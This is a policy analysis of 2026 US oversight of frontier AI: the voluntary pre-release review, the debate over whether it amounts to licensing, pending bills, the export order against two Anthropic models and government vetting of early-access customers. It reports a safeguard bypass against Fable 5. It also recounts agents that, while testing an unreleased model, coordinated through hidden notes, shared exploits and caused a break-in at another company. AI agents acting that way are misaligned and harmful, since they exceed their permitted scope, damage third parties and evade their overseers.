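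Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, left in November. Jay Clayton replaced him as acting director while remaining director of national intelligence and head of the Super Intelligence Force, the president's new AI task force. A former official said the change could concentrate more authority in the White House (Sabin, 2026, *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment*). A senior administration official said Clayton would stay only until the Senate confirmed Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, as Cairncross's successor.

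CISA's role in the task force has become uncertain. The order makes it one of three lead agencies, but Geller (2026) reports in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that the White House has left it out of public discussion of the task force. Experts told Geller that without CISA, the task force could struggle to work with critical infrastructure operators.

### Voluntary review or de facto licensing

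Critics call the arrangement de facto licensing, meaning that the review is voluntary on paper but developers cannot safely decline it. Adam Conner makes the fullest case for this view in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. His argument depends on the sequence of events. The Commerce Department forced two Anthropic models off the market on 12 June. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light" for a broad launch. Conner argues that the action against Anthropic is now an unspoken threat behind every request the government makes of a developer.

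Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a dangerous model. He objects to letting officials make such decisions in secret and at their own discretion. He says they could give one political party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election and refuse the other's, or delay one company's model while clearing one from a rival in which the president's family had invested. He does not allege that either has happened.

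Critics on both the left and the right have made this complaint. The Center for American Progress is a left-leaning think tank, and Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Semafor that the administration was concocting a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". He expected it to be "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's policy.

The White House says participation is voluntary, and the order's text supports this. Nothing in section 3 prohibits a developer from releasing a covered model without telling anyone. Law firms advising AI companies have still been wary. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the programme as "voluntary in form" but backed by substantial institutional machinery. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump AI Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) raises the possibility of "soft mandates" and notes that a secret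 threshold may let officials widen or narrow the review without telling the public.

Developers' cooperation is weak evidence for either side. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to CAISI's tests in 2024, when refusing carried no obvious penalty, and Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview before the order existed. In July 2026, Google announced that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. Google may have been afraid to refuse or may have wanted expert testers.

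The GPT-5.6 release is more revealing because OpenAI had intended an open launch, according to its chief executive, Sam Altman. He announced the limited preview on 26 June as "bad news". OpenAI told the government who the preview customers were. It delayed the general launch by 13 days, until 9 July, at the request of an administration that had just forced a competitor's models off the market. OpenAI may also have shared the officials' concerns, but Altman's message suggests that the delay was not the company's own preference.

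The White House would have a strong reply to its critics if a developer declined a review, launched its model and suffered no consequences, but OpenAI and Google both complied. Their cases came before officials had finished the framework, so they show how the administration uses its influence rather than how the written rules work.

The White House is right about the law, and Conner is right about the incentives facing the few companies that sell closed frontier models. Developers of open models face no licensing in any sense. Even for the large companies, the word "licensing" makes the arrangement sound slightly better than it is, because an applicant for an ordinary licence can read the criteria, gets a decision and can usually appeal.

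### De Mooy's five questions

De Mooy accepts that a security review before release is reasonable in principle. She distinguishes a governed process from mere discretion by asking whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could answer five questions. The table lists the answers available from the order and official statements, excluding leaks.

| Question | What is public | What is missing |
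|---|---|---|
| What makes a model covered? | Cyber capabilities above a threshold that the NSA's director sets | The threshold, the tests and the standard of evidence |
| How long can a review last, and what happens when time runs out? | Government access for up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | When the clock starts, whether officials can extend it, and whether the developer may then go ahead |
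| Who decides who gets access, and by what criteria? | Developers and the government select trusted partners together | The criteria, and who prevails if they disagree |
| What can a developer do about a wrong decision? | The order gives it no right to enforce in court | Whether officials must give reasons or reconsider |
| What will the public learn, and when? | The order requires no publication | Whether officials will ever report results |

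The public record only partly answers the first three questions. The answers to the last two are fairly clear but bleak, because the order provides no appeal and makes no commitments to the public.

De Mooy wants developers to be able to predict, before training ends, whether their models will be reviewed. A capability test makes this difficult because nobody can measure a model's hacking skills until the model exists. The amount of computing used in training is known earlier, and both American and European lawmakers have used it as a threshold. But developers can stay just under the threshold, better algorithms make it outdated, and a little further training can add dangerous skills. De Mooy would therefore use a public computing or capability figure only as a first screen, followed by secret tests. The screen would catch some harmless models, which seems acceptable in exchange for advance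 notice.

When the review period ends, she would let the developer release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power and explained why. Every review would end in one of five ways: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a delay of fixed length, or restriction under a named law. A developer that disagreed would receive a written explanation and could appeal to a different authority. These rules would not require the government to publish any test questions.

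She writes that about 100 organisations had early access by August, under unpublished criteria. Without published criteria, researchers, smaller firms and civil society groups have no basis for requesting access.

De Mooy also points out that the review examines one model at a time, while some dangers arise when many AI agents work together. Better procedure would not close this gap. OpenAI researchers described an example in an August conference talk, which Nolan summarised. Agents testing an unreleased model got stuck on security tasks and began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The notes grew into a kind of message board where the agents shared partial exploits and divided up work, and the episode led to a break-in at another company, Hugging Face. This happened inside OpenAI before any release, so a review timed to a model's release to partners could easily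 have come too late.

### Bills in Congress

An executive order cannot create new penalties or a licensing system unless a law authorizes them, and the next president can revoke the order. Several bills would give oversight of frontier AI a statutory basis.

The most detailed is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced with four colleagues on 23 July. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) presents it as part of a wider package, the Great American AI Act. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its duties grow with the size of the developer, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026):

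- Every frontier developer would publish a report on a new model's capabilities and risks by the time it deploys the model.
- Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly independent audit.
- Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by a new under secretary in the Commerce Department, which could see unredacted records at any time.

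The bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but it does not require a government test before release. Catastrophic risk broadly means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Congress would receive every order.

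No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That would rule out some uses of export controls, but perhaps not those justified on other grounds, such as technology theft.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A company could therefore give METR an unreleased model for evaluation without publishing anything. A preview for chosen customers would count as deployment, so the public would get a report on the model while most people still could not use it.

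The FRONTIER Act would resolve most of De Mooy's questions with a public threshold, time limits, an appeal and reports to Congress. But it does not specify who gets early access, or on what criteria. It would also stop states from imposing their own requirements on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports, which would be a serious loss if the federal office turned out to be weak. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill, H.R. 9925, as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It will lapse if it has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

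The draft Great American AI Act would write CAISI into law and have the Commerce Secretary appoint its director (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The director would oversee evaluations of AI systems from the United States and rival countries. This would restore a civilian testing role, but a director who answers to the Secretary would not be independent of the administration.

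A bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would go further. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers above a computing threshold to submit their models to a Department of Energy testing programme before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Of these proposals, it comes closest to the mandatory preclearance that Executive Order 14409 disclaims.

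## The June 2026 export-control order against two Anthropic models

Ten days after President Trump signed an order that said it created no licensing requirement for AI models, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let foreigners use two of its models. The department acted under export-control law, which governs what American companies may send abroad. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone.

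Fable 5 was already on general sale when the order arrived, while only vetted partners could use the less restricted Mythos 5. The order covered both models in the same way, and Commerce lifted it partly in return for Anthropic's promises about unreleased models.

### From the launch to the lifting of the order

Anthropic launched both models on Tuesday 9 June. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards good enough for such a model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), its own staff, the US government, UK AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the launch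 several times and met no objection (Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026)).

Researchers at Amazon then found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards against cyber misuse, and Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials urged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models, including those of other companies. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, has put at least $13 billion into the company.

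Anthropic says the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without further details. Anthropic let the deadline pass. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and by about 10 p.m. both models were offline.

News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, reports that until further notice the letter required Anthropic to apply for an individual licence before any export, re-export or transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

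Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday 16 June. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Lutnick twelve questions about the order's legal and factual basis. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable 5, sued the government.

Lutnick partly relaxed the order on 26 June. He wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex to his letter, to their foreign employees or to Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Reuters counted more than 100 companies and institutions among the named organisations, as The State of AI noted. Fable 5 stayed under the order, so on a strict reading Anthropic's foreign engineers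 still could not work on it, even though its filters needed repair and they could now work with Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day. Lutnick described the intervening two weeks as work to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists the three commitments by Anthropic that his letter relied on: to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing current and future models, and to report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

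Anthropic had also trained a new filter, which it said blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The company acknowledged in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

### Competing accounts of the trigger

David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI, gave the administration's version on X the day after the shutdown. He wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found the bypass, that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. The administration then issued the order reluctantly, according to a summary of his post in Fortune (2026). An official told Axios that colleagues had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade the company to act, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account of a sudden call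 at 1 p.m.

The two sides also disagreed about how serious the bypass was. Sacks said it made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic later ran the examples from Amazon's report through other models and found that several weaker ones could identify the same software flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the report's one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read the report when Anthropic shared it with her, also thought the government's response was out of proportion. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

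Some officials had other reasons for concern. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one person who said the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this when they discussed the bypass and the export controls. The Washington Post, as summarised by Herrera and Nolan, reported that officials had lost trust in Anthropic when it added about 50 organisations to a list of Mythos users that officials had approved. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. The Post also reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 went on sale.

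An earlier dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon made the motive for the export order harder to judge. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and the administration had labelled the company a "supply chain risk". Sacks denied that the dispute was connected to the order, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company.

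In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reported that he pointed to CAISI when asked whether his bureau had done the evaluation. His account is hard to reconcile with the rest of the record. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, and Transformer had reported that CAISI's tests before the order had little influence on it.

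Amazon's report explains the timing of the order, but probably not the whole decision. If the NSA was already asking for controls, the report gave officials an occasion to do what some of them already wanted. The suspicion about China rests on a single unnamed source, but it fits the legal text better than the bypass does. Lutnick relied on a rule about foreign military intelligence, and his letter of 26 June discussed "diversion risks", the risk that a model would reach someone who should not have it.

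An official also told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own systems (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). That reason has little to do with nationality, since an American criminal could exploit a bypass as easily as a foreign one. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the administration wanted Fable 5 off the market for everyone and used export law to do it. Officials' first demand on Friday supports this view, because they asked Anthropic to take the models down, not to screen out foreigners.

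### From export to deemed export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control civilian items that also have military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets out the details in the Export Administration Regulations, which cover software and intangible technology as well as physical goods.

In the simplest case, an export means sending or taking an item out of the United States. The regulations also cover re-export from one foreign country to another and transfers within a foreign country. Lutnick's letter covered all three, according to the summary in HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*.

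An export can also take place entirely inside the United States. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there, the law treats the release as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For example, showing controlled designs to a French colleague in California counts as an export to France.

Most news reports described the order as a ban on "foreign nationals", and some said only US citizens could still use the models. The letter used the term "foreign person", which broadly means anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. A German citizen with a green card is a foreign national but not a foreign person, so they could have used Fable 5 in the United States if Anthropic had kept it running.

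Companies usually learn whether they need a licence from a public control list, which has an entry for each kind of item. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that added an entry for AI models. It required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, as Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explained. Weights are the billions of numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, which it said would have stifled innovation. Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) describes the entry for weights as unenforced rather than repealed, but the known accounts of the June letter do not cite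 that entry.

Lutnick instead used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a single company by privately notifying it. The letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. No previous order had covered every foreign person in the world.

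The letter cited two legal powers. One is a regulation, section 744.22, which lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence user in specified countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The other, from the 2018 act, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

Neither legal basis fits the order neatly. The regulation concerns spies in particular countries, so it is an odd basis for barring a Danish hospital. The emerging-technology power has no such geographical limit, but the four House members read the act as requiring Commerce to consult other agencies and give public notice first, and they asked whether it had done so (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). Kessler later acknowledged that no interagency review had taken place and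 said that "is informed" letters do not need one. That may be true under the regulation, but it does not show that Commerce could use the emerging-technology power without the process the members described.

### Whether answering a query exports a model

Fable 5 runs in a data centre. Customers send it prompts and receive text back, but they never receive the model. Whether this is an export depends on what has crossed the border.

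Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, wrote *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) three days after the order, before the letter became public. He found the government's legal framework plausible on its face. The model weights fit export law best, since they are the technology itself. But they stay on the server, so a rule about weights would hardly affect customers. It would apply to foreign staff at Anthropic who handle them, perhaps including researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

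The government could make a broader argument based on the model's answers. The regulations define technology to include information necessary for developing or using a controlled item, and they control some equipment and software for cyberattacks. An answer that explained how to build such software might therefore be controlled technology, and sending it to someone abroad would be an export. This reasoning works for a few dangerous answers. Rozenshtein thought that to justify a ban on every answer, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably block the dangerous ones. The order's legality would then depend on the disputed facts about Amazon's bypass.

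Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, written after the letter came out, finds another problem with this argument. Lutnick required a licence for the models themselves and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone build. The government could have written an order about particular kinds of output instead.

That leaves access to the running model, where the essay's objection concerns the word "release". A deemed export requires a release of technology. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release and that merely potential access to technology is not one. A user of Fable 5 sees neither its weights nor its code. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* also cites several advisory opinions since 2009 in which BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

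The government would probably reply that giving someone access to a model can resemble a slow release of the technology, because the model's answers can be used for distillation. In distillation, someone sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains another model on the answers. This can transfer some of the model's abilities abroad without anyone obtaining its weights, and Anthropic has itself accused foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing it.

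The Harvard essay responds with a comparison to ordinary software. People write and read a program as source code, and computers run it as object code. The regulations exclude object code from deemed exports, so handing over a whole program in that form is not a deemed export, even though an expert can laboriously work back to the source code. The essay argues that access to a model should likewise not count as a deemed export just because the model could be distilled.

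This argument is persuasive for foreigners inside the United States. It is weaker for customers overseas, because the exclusion applies only to deemed exports, and sending object code abroad is an ordinary export. Even so, a customer in Paris gets only answers from Fable 5, whereas someone who downloads a program gets the program itself. The risk of distillation is also a better reason to limit bulk use than to ban single questions, because distillation takes a very large number of queries.

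In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control access to items over a network (Crowell & Moring, 2026). Rozenshtein takes the vote as a sign that existing law does not cover such access. However, one chamber's vote in 2026 is weak evidence of what a 2018 act means, and BIS's own opinions are better evidence for the same conclusion. The bill was still pending on 25 June, according to FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Even if enacted, the Senate's version would not have supported Lutnick's order, because it covers listed items that a "foreign person of concern" reaches through a cloud infrastructure service, and the order covered allies as well as adversaries.

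The Treasury's sanctions on Russia restrict some cloud services, so the government can regulate access to a service when a statute allows it. But those sanctions rest on a separate emergency-powers law, which covers "transactions" and exempts informational materials, and Commerce cannot automatically rely on that law's wider scope.

Practising lawyers have disagreed too. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* presents the government's case, which it calls persuasive, that officials who fear a dangerous leak should stop it first and settle the technical argument afterwards. This is a good reason to act quickly, but it assumes that using the model is an export. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter stood on "very shaky legal ground", because Commerce was relying on powers never designed for publicly accessible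 AI systems.

Commerce seems to have treated using a model as exporting it. On 26 June Lutnick exempted more than 100 organisations and their foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Most of them presumably use the model remotely and never handle its weights, so they would have needed an exemption only if Commerce counted use as export.

The government has a strong claim to control model weights and an arguable one to control particular dangerous answers sent abroad. Its claim is weakest when a foreign employee in California asks Fable 5 to tidy a spreadsheet. No court has ruled on these claims because Legion dropped its lawsuit after Lutnick lifted the order, as Legion's lawyers recount in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

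### A team of ten with four foreign nationals

Suppose that Anthropic had kept both models running for everyone the order did not bar, and that an American evaluation group had ten employees: six US citizens, an Indian permanent resident of the United States, two Canadians on American work visas and a Briton working from London. The table shows whether each person could use the models without a licence under the broad and narrow readings of "export".

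| Team member | If using the model is an export | If only handing over weights is an export |
|---|---|---|
| Six US citizens in the United States | May use both models | May use both models and handle weights |
| Indian permanent resident in the United States | May use both models | May use both models and handle weights |
| Two Canadians on work visas | May not use either model | May use both models but not handle weights |
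| Briton in London | May not use either model | May use both models but not receive weights |

Four members of the team are foreign nationals, but only three are foreign persons. The other seven would have to be careful about travel, because the order covered any destination as well as any foreign person. On the broad reading, an American who logged in from a conference in Paris would cause an export to France.

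The three barred colleagues could still write test questions, build the scoring software and work on other models. It is less clear whether they could read transcripts. The letter named the models but not their outputs, so reading ordinary answers seems permissible. But a transcript containing a working attack might itself count as controlled technology, and a cautious lawyer would probably keep it from them. In that case, they could not see the most important results of the tests they designed.

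A tester with white-box access who can copy the weights has received the technology itself, so even the narrow reading bars all three from such access. A mixed team could keep everyone involved by limiting itself to ordinary queries, but only if the narrow reading is right.

The group could not solve this by applying for a licence itself, because Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to apply. The group would also need to know the immigration status of everyone who worked with the model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls to check users' nationality.

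In practice, none of the ten could use either model after the evening of 12 June, because Anthropic had shut both down. From 26 June, all ten could have used Mythos 5 if their employer was listed in the annex, because the exemption covered foreign employees. As worded, it did not cover a visiting student or an outside contractor. If the employer was not listed, the team had to wait. CAISI, a government body, had tested Fable 5's new safeguards by the time Commerce lifted the order, while ordinary customers had no access to the model.

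Anthropic had the same problem with its own staff. According to Axios, many are foreign-born and need its models for their work. A company can ask its employees for proof of status, but Anthropic could not do this for hundreds of millions of users in one evening. The nationality rule would therefore have been workable for a small preview, but it became a general shutdown because Fable 5 was on public sale.

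### The terms for the next unreleased model

An unreleased model is an easier target for such an order. The regulations exempt software that a company has already made widely available, which the Harvard essay describes as a plausible defence for Anthropic. That exemption would not cover a model with fifty approved users. The developer would know who those users were, so it could bar the foreign ones and keep serving the Americans. No large group of customers would notice and complain, and the letter could stay secret.

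Anthropic also promised to give designated government partners access to any future model that materially advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to its safeguards, before a broad release. It offered them staff, computing power and prompt warnings about serious bypasses of the safeguards. Much of this resembles the voluntary review in Executive Order 14409, but Anthropic announced these promises on the day that Commerce withdrew an order backed by criminal penalties.

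According to S&P Global, Kessler told the House committee that his bureau could restrict the spread of a model if its developer ignored the executive order's process, and that companies now knew this. A month earlier, an official had told Axios that anything at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration.

No published rule defines that level. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, describes two possible tests. A government could control only models that give adversaries abilities they cannot get elsewhere, or it could control any model with a sensitive ability. Anthropic defended Fable 5 by arguing that other models could do the same things, which matters only under the first test. Hoefer takes the broader test seriously because nobody can recall an ability once it has spread. He also expects officials to gradually adopt it,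 since it is much easier to apply than a comparison with every other model in the world.

The narrower test would still cover many unreleased models, because new abilities tend to appear in them first. Under that test, restricting Fable 5 would have been hard to justify if Anthropic's comparisons were sound, but there would still have been a reasonable case for restricting Mythos 5. The order did not distinguish between the two models on this basis.

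Anthropic has proposed a scale for judging bypasses, and is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale measures how much ability a bypass gives an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Based on Anthropic's own tests, Amazon's bypass would score low on the first measure. The scale needs outside scrutiny because developers are writing it, but the government had not published one of its own.

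Amodei accepts some government control. Two days before the order, he had called for mandatory testing by a qualified third party, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Anthropic objected to how the government acted, arguing that it should block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in law. According to Spencer Fane, the 30 June letter contains no criteria for a new order and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. The firm had represented Legion against the government, but its description is consistent with the letter's conditions as reported in Baran (2026), *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

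The government still had a say in who could use Mythos 5 after the licence requirement ended. As of 30 June, Anthropic had restored the model only to the American organisations that the government had approved on 26 June. It was still coordinating with officials over access for the remaining American and foreign Glasswing partners, although no export order now required it to.

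## Government approval of early-access customers: Mythos Preview, GPT-5.6 and Gold Eagle

The US government began to influence who could use unreleased models two months before it turned to export controls. In April 2026 officials opposed giving more users access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. In June they reviewed OpenAI's first customers for GPT-5.6, and in July CNBC reported that both companies would need government approval for new partners in their cyber programmes.

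### The April objection to more Mythos users

Project Glasswing started with about 50 organisations, and Anthropic soon proposed adding roughly 70 more. Administration officials told the company they opposed this, according to Security Boulevard's *White House Pushes Back Against Anthropic’s Mythos Expansion*. They were worried about misuse and about whether Anthropic had enough computing capacity.

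The worry about misuse had some basis. Reuters reported on 22 April that unauthorised users had reached Mythos through an outside vendor's systems. *Anthropic Claude Mythos*, a bulletin from California's emergency services office (Cal OES), says that Anthropic revoked their access and reported no other such problems. Each new organisation on the list brings its own staff and suppliers, so a list of 120 gives intruders more ways in than a list of 50.

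The worry about capacity was more self-interested. Government agencies were already using the model for security work, and officials feared that more users would slow it down for them. Anthropic had arranged for more computing power, but not all of it was ready. A large customer would normally pay for guaranteed capacity, but the government instead opposed giving other customers access.

The objection did not last long. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations, more than twice the number officials had opposed adding in April. CTV News' *Anthropic Mythos access to grow four-fold to about 200 Glasswing partners* gave the new total. Anthropic said it had worked closely for several weeks with its partners, the security industry and the US government before the expansion. Each new organisation had to meet the company's security requirements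 before receiving the model, which partly addressed the concern about misuse.

It is unclear whether officials agreed to all 150. The Washington Post reported about 50 additions to an officially approved list, which suggests that the government was already vetting individual Mythos users before it made any request to OpenAI.

### Twenty approved customers for GPT-5.6

GPT-5.6 is a family of three models, Sol, Terra and Luna, of which Sol is the most capable. In late June the White House's cyber office and its science and technology office asked OpenAI to limit the launch to a small group of approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Sam Altman discussed the model on 24 June with Commerce Secretary Lutnick,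 who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

A source told Axios that officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate. OpenAI's results partly support the comparison. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, which tests attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine, while producing about a third as much text. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and the building blocks of an attack but did not build a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI therefore placed Sol below the "Critical" cyber threshold in its safety policy.

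The limited preview covered all three models, although OpenAI described Terra as roughly level with the older GPT-5.5 at half the price. Neither officials nor OpenAI explained why the smaller models were included, but it may have been because all three had improved at cyber tasks.

The approval process was informal. OpenAI sent the government a list of customers and received feedback on it, company executives told reporters in a briefing, according to WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*. The executives said they could not share details of how officials decided. OpenAI said publicly only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government, but Altman told staff in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer" (Quartz, 2026). The public wording could describe a simple notification, but the executives' account of lists and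 feedback better fits the memo, which describes a power to refuse.

The first group had roughly 20 customers, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), an Associated Press story published by AsiaOne. OpenAI did not name them and planned to add more the following week, including some international partners.

The restriction lasted 13 days, from 26 June to the general launch on 9 July. The White House cleared that launch after technical tests and talks with OpenAI's executives, according to an Axios report cited by Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*. However, a White House official told Axios that the administration had given no approval or clearance because OpenAI did not need it. The restriction may have delayed the launch by less than 13 days. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger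 rollout of its most powerful model*, report that the company had planned two more weeks of human testing before the launch.

OpenAI complied but argued against repeating the arrangement. Altman told staff the company had made clear to the government that this was "not our preferred long term model". In its public statement, OpenAI objected that such a process keeps the best tools from developers, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It accepted a limited preview as the fastest way to a general release, and said it was working with officials on a "repeatable process" for later models.

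The company had a commercial interest in wider access, since it can earn little from a model that only 20 customers may use. But its point about defenders is still good. The best reason to limit access to a model that can hack is to let defenders use it first, and a group of 20 can include very few of them.

### Gold Eagle and the CNBC report

On 14 July the administration launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. Companies report flaws, often found with AI's help, and the clearinghouse verifies them, ranks them by urgency and shares information about fixes. The White House (2026) said Gold Eagle would reduce duplicate scanning and was already receiving and ranking flaws. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) identifies its legal basis as section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409, so it is separate from the model reviews in section 3. The Treasury houses it, with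 support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

Three days later, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* described a much larger role for Gold Eagle. A person familiar with the matter said it would put the White House in charge of "greenlighting" which companies could use new models. One person also said that Anthropic and OpenAI would need explicit government approval for the partners in future rollouts. This would apply to Project Glasswing and to Daybreak, OpenAI's similar programme for its own cyber model. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* concluded that the government would gain "de facto distribution authority" without a law or a regulator.

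In the White House's denial, an official told CNBC that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies" and that any testing or meetings with government experts were voluntary.

The claim that Gold Eagle itself approves customers rests on only one unnamed source, and the White House's announcement does not mention access to models. In August, Anthropic described Gold Eagle as a coordinated effort to fix vulnerabilities. That work could overlap with approving customers, because an office that decides who scans which software needs to know who has the best tools for it. But no public document gives Gold Eagle a role in deciding who gets access.

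There is much stronger evidence for CNBC's broader claim that officials were choosing who could have new models. OpenAI had submitted its customers for review three weeks earlier, and Lutnick had restored access to Mythos 5 only for organisations he listed. The denial fits both events if it means that a company makes the final decision after officials say which customers they will accept.

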